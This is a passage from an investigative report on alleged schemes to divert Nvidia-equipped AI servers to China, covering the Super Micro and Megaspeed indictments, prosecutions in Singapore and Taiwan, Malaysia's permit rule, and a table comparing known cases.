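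The first indictment, unsealed on 19 March 2026, charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Super Micro in 1993; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. On 8 December the court unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the first. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), the new indictment added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and linked the scheme to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

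| Person or company | Alleged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liaw | director and senior vice-president of Super Micro; steered orders and pressed for their approval | pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
| Chang | manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office; steered orders and undermined audits | fugitive |
| Sun | broker and Super Micro contractor; arranged orders and staged dummy servers | pleaded guilty in October 2026 |
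| Shao | owner of a Chinese electronics company; financed purchases for Megaspeed and its customers | fugitive, believed to be in China |
| "Company-1" | pass-through company in Southeast Asia; declared end user | not publicly identified by prosecutors |
| Freight firm | repacked the servers in unmarked boxes | not publicly identified by prosecutors |
| Megaspeed | customer behind some of the orders | not charged, under criminal investigation |
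| Super Micro | maker of the servers | not charged |

### From the factory to China

The Justice Department described the route in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, its announcement of the March indictment. Liaw and Chang, on the seller's side, worked with brokers who had customers in China, and they told executives at the pass-through company what to order from Super Micro, which a genuine cloud company would have decided itself.

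Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. From there they went to the pass-through company in Southeast Asia. The route would have looked normal to a customs officer, since a manufacturer has good reason to move goods through its own regional site. At the time, a Southeast Asian buyer with no Chinese parent company ordinarily needed no licence, so the false end-user statement also kept the orders away from American licensing officials.

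The pass-through company then had a freight firm move the servers from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes, which hid the contents on the journey to China. The Justice Department does not say whether the freight firm knew the shipments were illegal. The repacking also left genuine Super Micro boxes behind. When inspectors later came, dummy servers stood in Super Micro boxes, but prosecutors do not say whether these were the boxes left over from the repacking.

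The defendants allegedly used encrypted messages to decide how many servers to order and where in China to send them. If prosecutors can show those messages to a jury, they will not need to rely on shipping records to prove that the defendants knew the destination.

### What the two dollar figures measure

The pass-through company's purchases totaled $2.5 billion, according to the March announcement. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers, about a fifth of that total, went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often describe the full $2.5 billion as diverted.

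The true value of the servers sent to China is probably well above $510 million if the other allegations are right. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, states that the pass-through company "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying, and that brokers sent most of the servers to China. Most of $2.5 billion is more than $1.25 billion, and Epoch AI uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. The December indictment alleges a scheme to divert more than $2.5 billion worth, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), but that figure may be the amount planned rather than the amount that arrived.

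Even the $510 million would buy about 1,600 to 1,800 B200 servers at that summer's US price, which was roughly $280,000 to $326,000 each, going by the Financial Times' comparison with Chinese prices. Over three weeks, that is around 80 servers a day, or an order the size of William's every four days.

The dates are slightly uncertain. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the March indictment that cites the court filing, describes these servers as sold to the pass-through company during those weeks and then diverted. On that reading, some may have reached China after mid-May.

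Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May, and Gate of the Era began receiving its first large shipment in the middle of that month. The timing and the brand are consistent with the servers in the Financial Times investigation having come through the pass-through company. But Epoch AI warns that nobody can tell how many of them did and how many came from smaller smugglers, so the two totals may include some of the same machines.

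The payments passed through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, the court district that includes Manhattan. This probably helps explain why prosecutors there have the case, even though the server maker is in California and the buyer was in Asia.

### Insiders and the compliance team

As the pass-through company's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted.

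Liaw was a senior vice-president and founder of Super Micro and, from 2023, a member of its board. When compliance staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases, he pressed them to "speed up their compliance review", according to the indictment as reported in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026). An employee who wanted to stop an order would therefore have had to overrule a director.

Chang allegedly worked with executives at the pass-through company to manage what auditors could see, arranged for an auditor whom the indictment describes as "friendly", and helped produce false leases. The leases were meant to show that the company had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

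The invented data centre space would have had to hold about 10,000 eight-GPU servers, since Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips. If each server drew as much power as Nvidia's own H100 server, they would need about 100 megawatts before cooling. William needed about 3 megawatts for his 300 servers, and he rented a real data centre. Renting thirty times as much capacity for show would have been very expensive compared with a false lease, which cost almost nothing. But the lease would have been fairly easy to expose, because an auditor can ask the landlord and power supplier of a data centre that size.

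Prosecutors say the purpose was to "drive sales and generate revenues", and their March announcement mentions no bribe. Liaw's messages, quoted in the December indictment, also fit a sales motive. That motive makes some of the brokers' earlier stories easier to believe. Mike, the Hong Kong dealer with 600 servers in his warehouse, attributed his supply to strong relationships with sales representatives. His account suggests that a willing salesperson was very useful to a smuggler, though it does not show that any of the representatives knew where the servers were going.

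The allegations also point to a problem for compliance teams, which usually check an outsider's story and rely on their sales colleagues to know the customer. If those colleagues help the customer write its answers, asking more questions may only produce more false documents.

### Dummy servers at two inspections

By the time Super Micro audited the pass-through company in August 2025, many of the servers had allegedly gone to China. The defendants and their partners filled rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, physical replicas that did not work. The Justice Department published photographs of some of the dummies.

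The replicas were consistent with the company's claim that it was storing the servers, since an auditor would expect to find stored servers boxed and switched off. William's servers, by contrast, had to be running when Nvidia visited Johor Bahru, so a dummy would have failed that inspection. The smugglers who copied serial numbers in 2024 sometimes also had to change the number in the operating system, which is unnecessary for a server in storage.

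Some of the same dummies were used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit in which US officials check that exported goods are where the exporter declared them to be. Before the visit, Sun and another broker unpacked dummy servers in a warehouse. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then put the dummies back in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

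Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The deception combined the right number of boxes, the right serial numbers and a person on site to explain them.

It is less clear whom the dummies fooled. They probably passed the August audit, since nobody would have reused them in December if Super Micro had discovered they were fake, but a "friendly" auditor may have mattered more than a convincing replica. The Justice Department describes only an attempt to pass the December inspection. Epoch AI states that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the pass-through company long before the charges became public, so the officials may have arrived with doubts. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months after the visit.

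Somebody also had to make or buy thousands of replicas, ship them to the warehouse and store them for months. If the replicas had cost $1,000 each, 5,000 of them would have cost $5 million, only 0.2 per cent of what the pass-through company spent on real servers. But an order for thousands of empty server cases is unusual, and the supplier would have had records of it. The Justice Department has not said who made the replicas.

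### Shao and the orders for Megaspeed

The March indictment described how the servers moved but did not identify who was behind the purchases. The December indictment partly answers that question, alleging that Shao financed purchases of Nvidia servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the servers' shipment to China.

Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen, owns several companies, including one that develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). He allegedly used his companies as a front so that orders would not appear to come from Megaspeed or China. The indictment describes his electronics company as affiliated with both Megaspeed and the Chinese military.

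Financing matters at this scale because a server maker expects payment long before a customer in China sees the goods. A dealer has about $3 million at risk while ten servers are in transit, and about $300 million with 1,000 servers. The published allegations do not establish whether Shao used his own money, loans or customer deposits, so it is unclear who would have borne the loss if customs had seized a shipment. They also tie his financing to Megaspeed and its customers, but that may not cover the whole $2.5 billion, since Jamie McDonald, the US attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants acted for them "among others".

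Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) describes the messages in the indictment in detail, though the site uses AI tools to produce its stories and based this one on official and press reports. Shao had visited Super Micro's California office around early January 2025. In late February, the company put a compliance hold on Megaspeed. Sun told Liaw that Super Micro did not consider Megaspeed a customer because it could not pass the compliance checks. Liaw allegedly responded by having Sun place an order on Shao's behalf for more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company. He texted Sun that Megaspeed was the real buyer.

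If that is accurate, the hold blocked sales under one name but did not stop the buyer from trying to order under another. The scheme would also have involved at least a plan for another buyer of record, because Company-1 was in Southeast Asia. Inquisitr does not report whether the Japanese order went ahead.

On or about 1 April, Liaw thanked Shao for "bringing big business". Servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China over three weeks starting later that month, although the published accounts do not connect the message to those shipments. In July, Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for a new allocation and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" At eight GPUs each, that would be about 2,000 chips, nearly as many as in William's whole order.

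These messages are stronger evidence that the buyer was concealed than that the destination was. Megaspeed is based in Singapore and ran servers in Malaysia, so a defence lawyer could argue that Liaw knew Megaspeed was behind an order but believed the hardware would stay in Southeast Asia. That would still be a serious breach of the company's rules, but prosecutors have to prove that he conspired to send servers to China without a licence. The alleged messages about delivery locations in China are much stronger evidence against that defence than the ones about Megaspeed.

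In October 2025 the New York Times published an article about whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips through Megaspeed. According to the indictment, Liaw sent Shao a screenshot, and Shao replied with a sobbing emoji. The emoji proves little, but the exchange shows that both men knew of the public suspicions about Megaspeed two months before Sun allegedly prepared the dummy servers for the Commerce Department.

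#### Whether Megaspeed was the pass-through company

Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different firms, because press reports named Megaspeed's suppliers as Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, not Super Micro.

The December allegations support that judgement. Super Micro put Megaspeed on hold in late February 2025, but it sold the pass-through company servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars that spring and was still auditing that company in August. The two are therefore unlikely to be the same company. The simplest explanation is that Megaspeed was one of the customers hidden behind other buyers. Prosecutors have not said how much of the pass-through company's $2.5 billion, if any, was for Megaspeed.

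### Megaspeed's own imports

Megaspeed also bought Nvidia hardware openly, in much larger quantities than any of the brokers described so far. The evidence about these imports comes mainly from Bloomberg's reporting and is separate from the indictments. From its founding in 2023 until November 2025, the company imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to the passage Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs.

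The difference is 50,000 GPUs, or 37 per cent of the imports. At the average import value of about $34,000 per GPU, they would be worth $1.7 billion. They would fill 6,250 eight-GPU servers, too many for a few misplaced machines to explain the gap.

Still, the gap between the import records and Nvidia's count does not show that the missing GPUs went to China. Some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed could have sold some, perhaps lawfully, to another company in the region. Nvidia may also have made its count before the last imports arrived, which could explain part of the gap. And trade records can contain errors, for example if a shipment crosses the same border twice and is counted both times.

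The count also does not show what happened later to the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia did find. They could have left afterwards, as William's servers did, or Chinese companies could have rented them remotely, which was generally lawful in 2025. Export records and a physical count together are a good way to choose whom to investigate, but investigators still have to trace individual serial numbers to find out where a server went. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing GPUs reached China.

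Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because the company would not open some boxes, according to a Fortune report of the hearing cited by Oreskovic (2026) in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. This may explain part of the shortfall, since GPUs in sealed boxes might be missing from the catalogue but still be in the warehouse. However, the refusal looks much worse after the dummy-server allegations than it would have in 2024.

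#### Who owns Megaspeed

If Megaspeed's ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, every unlicensed shipment of advanced chips to the company since November 2023 would have broken US rules, even if all 136,000 GPUs were running in Malaysia.

C4ADS's 2026 analysis traced Megaspeed's owners and found an opaque web of people and companies that "may have ties" to China. Possible ties are not enough to meet the legal test, because a Chinese shareholder, or an owner with business interests in China, does not make a Singaporean company Chinese-headquartered. The finding gives a supplier good reason to ask more questions before selling, but it does not show that past sales needed a licence.

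C4ADS dates the $4.6 billion of imports to 2022–2025, while Epoch AI's account starts with Megaspeed's founding in 2023. Since the total is the same, both are almost certainly describing the same trade data and should not be read as independent confirmation of each other.

### What Nvidia knew about Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Super Micro put the company on hold in February 2025, and Nvidia added it to a no-sale list that June.

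Nvidia may not have known what the government and the server maker knew, since government investigations are normally confidential and server makers have no general duty to tell Nvidia which customers they reject. But Nvidia supplied Megaspeed directly, according to the reports Epoch AI relied on, and its staff had visited the sites to count servers.

This weakens one of Huang's arguments to the senators. He said under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from leaks by the company's "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports. That description fits the Super Micro servers well, because Nvidia sold chips to Super Micro, which sold servers to the pass-through company, which sent them on through brokers. It does not fit hardware that Nvidia sold directly to Megaspeed.

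Huang also told Congress that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to "get to the bottom" of the question. Five days after he appeared before the Senate committee, prosecutors unsealed an indictment stating that Megaspeed "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology to China while claiming to be a legitimate cloud company. Both statements can be honest, because prosecutors had private messages that Nvidia could not see, and the servers in the indictment reached their buyers through Super Micro. But a shortfall of 50,000 GPUs and a customer that refused to open boxes were at least reasons for suspicion, even if Nvidia did not regard them as evidence.

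The no-sale list could block a sale to Megaspeed only if the buyer gave that name. In July 2025, a month after Nvidia added Megaspeed to the list, Liaw allegedly invited Shao to order 256 more servers. An order from one of Shao's companies would not have matched the list, and Nvidia would have seen only Super Micro as its customer.

Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him and who led Megaspeed until 2025. He told the senators that the relationship continued after Nvidia stopped supplying the company. A chief executive with such a relationship has a conflict of interest whenever his staff must decide whether to trust the customer. The decision to blacklist Megaspeed is some evidence that the relationship did not protect the company, but it doesn't show whether employees felt free to raise doubts while Nvidia was still selling to it.

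Huang resigned in November 2026 after the relationship became public, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened, according to The Intelligencer's *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. The indictment does not name Alice Huang or accuse her of wrongdoing. However, it refers several times to an "Owner-1" of Megaspeed, and a person familiar with the case told Reuters that Owner-1 is Alice Huang.

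Nvidia said on 8 December that it was cooperating with the government. A week earlier, it had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export-control violations and reviewing its disclosures. The Straits Times reports no finding from that review.

### The replies and the court case

Megaspeed did not immediately respond to the December indictment. In November it said it ran a "legitimate and lawful business" and had procedures for complying with US export controls. It has also said it is conducting an internal inquiry.

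Super Micro presents itself as a victim of its own staff. On the day of the March indictment, the company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke company policy, that Liaw and Chang were on leave, and that it had dropped Sun as a contractor. Liaw later resigned from the board, and the independent directors began an investigation with outside lawyers and forensic accountants.

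The company's later statements are harder to reconcile. In December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process. But it had already dismissed several employees after its investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation into $2.5 billion China AI chip*, while maintaining that senior management had known nothing. It may have dismissed them for carelessness rather than for taking part. If the charges against Liaw, then a senior vice-president, are true, the claim about senior management can hardly apply to him.

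Super Micro also says that Megaspeed was "never" its customer (Gerut, 2026, *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang’s friend, says Megaspeed was ‘never’ its customer*). This is compatible with the indictment, in which prosecutors allege that the conspirators used other companies' names because Super Micro would not accept Megaspeed's.

Sun's plea is the only part of the case that goes beyond allegations. On 8 October 2026 he pleaded guilty to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment charged him with only the first three. The obstruction count probably relates to the dummy servers and his statements to the Commerce officer, though AsiaOne does not report the basis for it.

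The plea makes it much harder to argue that no smuggling took place, but it does not prove that Liaw, Chang or Shao took part, or establish the value of the servers that reached China. Sun could be an important witness because he allegedly dealt with Liaw on the orders and handled the dummy servers himself. His lawyer declined to comment, and no agreement to testify is publicly known.

Liaw denies the charges. The most serious, conspiring to violate the export-control law, carries up to 20 years in prison, and the smuggling and fraud conspiracies carry up to five years each. His trial was due to begin in November 2026. The court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to his defence, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The new allegations about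 Shao and Megaspeed could delay the trial again. Chang and Shao are out of reach for now, so a jury may hear the case against Liaw alone.

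## Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

Authorities in places that servers pass through can arrest some people whom American courts cannot reach, but usually not for breaking US rules. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors have instead charged people with lying to the companies that sold the servers. Prosecutors in Taiwan charged people with forging documents and breach of trust, an offence that covers employees who act against their employer's interests.

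### Aperia and the promise to the supplier

On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men over purchases of servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. Alan Wei Zhaolun was chief executive of Aperia Cloud Services, a local technology company, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie also worked there. The third man, Li Ming, is a Chinese citizen who allegedly controlled a separate company. Two weeks later prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

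Wei and Woon are accused of falsely stating that the servers would go only to the authorised end user, according to charge sheets reported in The Star's *Three charged with fraud that media linked to Nvidia chips* (2025). Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* identifies the suppliers as Dell and Super Micro. Police later named Asus as a supplier too. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) dates the alleged false statements from November 2023 to February 2025 and says each named one of three Aperia companies as the end user. By then prosecutors had also charged Jenny Lim, the finance chief of Aperia International.

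Prosecutors brought the most recent charges on 13 November 2026, against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, both Singaporean companies. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, or about 22 at a time, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). An eight-GPU server typically cost $300,000 to $400,000 in 2024, so $390 million would buy roughly 1,000 to 1,300. The 917 servers could therefore be most of the hardware in the case, although the police have not published their value.

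If Aperia planned those sales when it named itself as the end user, its statement was false wherever the servers ended up, so prosecutors would not have to trace any of them to China.

Shi's 41 charges are for money laundering, because the police treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. This extends the case to a buyer who may never have spoken to Dell or Super Micro. Prosecutors must show that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers came from a crime, and presumably must also prove Aperia's fraud.

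#### Li Ming's company

Li faces two fraud charges over statements to Super Micro in November 2023. He allegedly said that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, a company the police say he controlled, and that it would keep the servers and lease them to other companies.

If he invented the leasing story, it was a sensible choice, because renting out servers was generally lawful, so the supplier had no obvious reason to refuse the sale.

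Li also faces one charge each of running the company for a fraudulent purpose, helping someone access another company's bank account, and helping the director of another company neglect his duties. The last charge suggests that the director signed papers for a business someone else ran, though the police do not say this.

#### The route and the money

The servers under investigation went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singaporean market, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister said that products physically delivered to the country accounted for less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Singapore's customs officers so have little hardware to inspect, even though Singaporean companies sign many of the contracts.

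The published charges do not give a destination beyond Malaysia. *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips* (Hess, 2026) describes an allegation that the servers then went to China. Press reports have also linked the case to DeepSeek. Neither point appears in the police announcement of July 2026.

Wei allegedly used about S$38 million ($29 million) in criminal proceeds to help buy a S$55 million house in the most exclusive category of Singaporean property. The $29 million would be 7 to 8 per cent of the value of the transactions that prosecutors described in 2025. The police have barred him from selling the house.

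Wei pleaded not guilty in July 2026, when prosecutors raised the number of charges against him to 11 (Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Four of the six companies charged also face fraud counts. No verdict is known.

### Why Singapore did not charge Alice Huang

The investigation that produced the Aperia charges also covered Megaspeed and its head at the time, Alice Huang. Police interviewed Huang on 24 June 2025, the same day American officials carried out a check at Megaspeed in her presence, and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence to show she had committed an offence over Megaspeed's declarations. They returned her passport, gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information, and barred her from re-entering the country.

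The difference from the Aperia case is probably due to the statement the police had to disprove. They were trying to find out whether servers had been shipped out of Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. Unlike records of a sale between two Singaporean companies, records of such a shipment are outside Singapore. The police also wanted information from Super Micro, which the ministry says gave only limited cooperation even after Singapore asked Washington for help.

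Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began. After the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore would continue its own inquiry, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

### The Keelung indictment

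Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over an order for 130 Super Micro servers with B300 chips. At eight GPUs each, the servers would hold 1,040 chips. The prosecutors describe Chang Teng-lung, a senior partner manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch, as the central figure. Steven Chang of Super Micro, whom prosecutors charged in New York, is a different person. The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026) calls the Keelung case the first known criminal case against an Nvidia employee over AI chip smuggling.

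According to The Korea Times' *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case* (2026), eight defendants face charges of breach of trust and forging documents. The ninth is charged only in a related case about money taken from a distributor, according to Liberty Times. This is why some reports count eight defendants and others nine.

#### How the order got through

Nvidia allowed only approved customers to buy these servers and barred them from reselling. Orders for eight or more also required a visit to the site where the servers would run, according to a Central News Agency report on the indictment, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴* (王, 2026). If Nvidia used the same threshold in 2024, William's order for 300 servers in Malaysia was far above it.

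The buyer was a Taiwanese company called Feihu. Its actual head, a man surnamed Chen, allegedly arranged the resale. In February 2025 Feihu took control of a company in Japan to use as a stop on the route, and it obtained approved status. The group made its export plan that July, after learning that a customer wanted to buy.

The servers were supposed to run in a data centre owned by the Taiwanese telecoms company Chief Telecom. Prosecutors allege that the defendants knew the site had too little power and bandwidth for all 130. Even if each server drew 10.2 kilowatts, like an older H100 server, the order would have needed about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* reports that the group also used a sham lease to get past the manufacturers' checks, much as prosecutors allege in New York.

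Chang allegedly emailed senior people at Nvidia to say he had completed the check and ask them to approve the order. Super Micro then agreed to sell. Prosecutors also accuse him of hiding that Feihu did not have enough money for the purchase and that the payments came from a Chinese company. If they can prove he hid the source of the payments, Chang will find it hard to argue that he merely misjudged the capacity of a data centre.

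Delivery took place in three stages. The first two supplied the 74 servers that reached China, by routes that PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* sets out:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly from Taiwan to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and then Hong Kong | 8 |
| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

The 16 direct shipments are surprising, given how much effort went into arranging a Japanese company. Smugglers may have needed the detours more for the paperwork they showed to the manufacturers than for Taiwanese customs.

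#### The profit and who shared it

Prosecutors put the illegal gains from the 74 servers at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 per server. This must be profit rather than the sale price, since even a server with the older B200 chips cost about that much in the United States in 2025. Mike, the Hong Kong dealer, made about $83,000 per server in 2024 before expenses. The much higher margin on B300s is consistent with their scarcity in China, although the two figures may not deduct the same costs.

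Two senior salesmen at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary allegedly shared in the money. One of them, Lin, had handled the order. During the second stage of deliveries, his colleague Wang hinted that he knew the servers were going to China, and Lin agreed to give him a share to keep the scheme secret. 王 mentions no payment to Chang. Prosecutors may not need one, because breach of trust in Taiwan also covers an employee who breaks his duties to benefit somebody else.

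The related case involves the distributor Albatron. Lin allegedly took NT$39 million ($1.2 million) from it with its general manager and the head of another company. The manager and the company head confessed, and prosecutors asked the court for leniency. The Taipei Exchange, where Albatron's shares trade, separately fined it NT$1 million ($31,000), about a tenth of the profit on one server. The fine was for weak controls over Albatron's sales and purchases, according to 三立新聞網's *違法轉運高階伺服器至中國！青雲高層遭聲押 櫃買祭百萬重罰*.

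#### The replies

Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. They say Chang was evasive about the order and tried to blame other people. This suggests that he disputes their account, but his formal plea is not known.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath in a closed-door interview for the US House of Representatives on 2 December 2026 that he did not understand exactly why Taiwan had charged Chang and that an internal inquiry had found no wrongdoing, according to DIGITIMES's *NVIDIA法務長國會作證 稱不解台灣檢方為何起訴涉走私案員工* (2026). Nvidia's investigators can read Chang's email to his superiors but cannot search the other defendants' phones and bank accounts. Nvidia also has an interest in finding no wrongdoing, since a conviction would mean that its own employee had defeated its main check on large orders.

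Super Micro said that the arrests of two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities, but 三立新聞網 reports that Taiwan's coast guard came across the case during a drug investigation. Both could be true if the company helped identify the employees after the investigation began.

### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The chips were not yet on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, so the ministry relied on a catch-all provision in the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The provision requires exporters to notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving an unlisted item if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that somebody will misuse it.

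The permit requirement lets Malaysia act against the shipment itself. In Singapore, a company that bought servers without making any promise about them could send them on without committing fraud. A Malaysian company that did the same would now need a permit, even if it had been honest with its supplier. The rule does not cover remote rental or sales to other companies inside Malaysia.

There are no known prosecutions under Malaysia's rule. This is weak evidence about how strictly Malaysia enforces it, because William's, Earthmade's and Aperia's servers all passed through the country before the rule existed.

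### What prosecutors must prove

A US export charge requires prosecutors to know the most about the hardware's journey. They must show that the hardware needed a licence for its real destination or user, that nobody had one, and that the defendant deliberately broke the law. They can charge a conspiracy even if the goods never arrive, as they did over the Thai orders, but they must still prove a plan to send the goods to China.

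| Place | Main offence | What prosecutors must show | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | conspiracy to violate export controls | a deliberate plan to export without a required licence | 20 years |
| Singapore | fraud by false representation | a dishonest false statement to the supplier | 20 years |
| Taiwan | breach of trust and forgery | disloyalty to an employer; false documents | 5 years sought |

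The Taiwanese charges may reflect a gap in local law. 何 (2026), in *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*, states that Taiwanese law does not directly prohibit exporting such servers to China, although US rules still apply to them. The article cites no statute, but the prosecutors' choice of charges is consistent with this claim.

A fraud charge works well when an outsider deceives a supplier, as Aperia allegedly did. But if the supplier's own staff knew the truth, a defendant can argue that the supplier was not deceived. A breach of trust charge avoids much of this problem because the offence is the employee's disloyalty.

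Both approaches treat the companies that sold the hardware as victims, so their cooperation matters. Singapore needed records from Super Micro and got few. In Keelung, Chang's lawyers can point out that Nvidia, the employer he allegedly betrayed, has said under oath that it found nothing wrong.

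## What the cases share: the brokers' work and the move to servers

American, Singaporean and Taiwanese prosecutors have charged different offences over deals that worked in much the same way. The table lists those deals alongside ones that journalists found. Most entries rest on allegations or on sellers' own accounts. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) also mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence in one American prosecution.

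| Case | Date | Goods | Value | Declared buyer | Payment | Route to China | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Oct 2022 to July 2025 | H100s and other technology, over 20 shipments | tens of millions of dollars | unknown; freight companies received the goods | from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China | Singapore, Malaysia | unknown |
| Student courier | autumn 2023 | 6 loose cards | about $135,000 at Chinese prices | none known | $100 per chip to the courier | Singapore, in luggage | press |
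| Zheng, Kelly and English | Oct 2023 to Apr 2024 | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | about $170 million for the first 750 | two Thai companies | over $20 million in part payment | none shipped | supplier's check; anonymous email |
| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | servers, total number unknown | over $300 million | false but permissible end users | $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies | Malaysia, Singapore | unknown |
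| Aperia and Li Ming | Nov 2023 to Feb 2025 | servers, at least 917 | $390 million | Aperia companies; Luxuriate Your Life | unknown | Malaysia; onward route unconfirmed | unknown |
| Shenzhen merchant | Mar 2024 | 60 A100s | about $1.4 million at Chinese prices | unknown | unknown | from Singapore and Taiwan | press |
| Shenzhen seller | Apr 2024 | about 250 servers | $103 million | unknown | unknown | Hong Kong | press |
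| Mike | by May 2024 | 600 servers | $230 million | shell companies in several countries | unknown | Hong Kong | press |
| William | by Aug 2024 | 300 servers | $120 million | Malaysian shell company | unknown | Malaysia, Hong Kong | press |
| Hao Global | Oct 2024 to May 2025 | over 7,000 GPUs, many on baseboards | $160 million | Hao Global, for an American and then a Thai user | over $50 million wired from China | Singapore, Hong Kong; later Canada | detained shipment; tip |
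| Janford Realtor | from Oct 2024 | 400 A100s; later, 10 supercomputers and 50 loose H200s, stopped | unknown | Janford and a second American company | $3.89 million wired from China | Malaysia, Thailand | unknown |
| Super Micro | 2024 to 2025 | roughly 10,000 servers | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million sent on | "Company-1" in Southeast Asia | Shao financed some orders | Taiwan, Southeast Asia | unclear; compliance holds and a US inspection came first |
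| James Luo | early 2025 | more than a dozen Blackwell servers | about $8 million at asking prices | unknown | $3 million in escrow | unknown | press |
| Gate of the Era | May to July 2025 | probably 700 to 950 B200 servers | close to $400 million | unknown | usually on the spot in this market | unknown | press |
| Keelung | from July 2025 | 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China | $21.2 million in profit | Feihu | from a Chinese company | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; direct | drug investigation |

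The table leaves out Megaspeed's own imports because nobody has shown that the missing GPUs went to China. For Hao Global, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips as having arrived, citing the plea deal.

Journalists found seven of the 15 deals. They could learn prices from sellers but could not demand bank records, so most of the evidence about payment comes from the American prosecutions.

### The brokers' work

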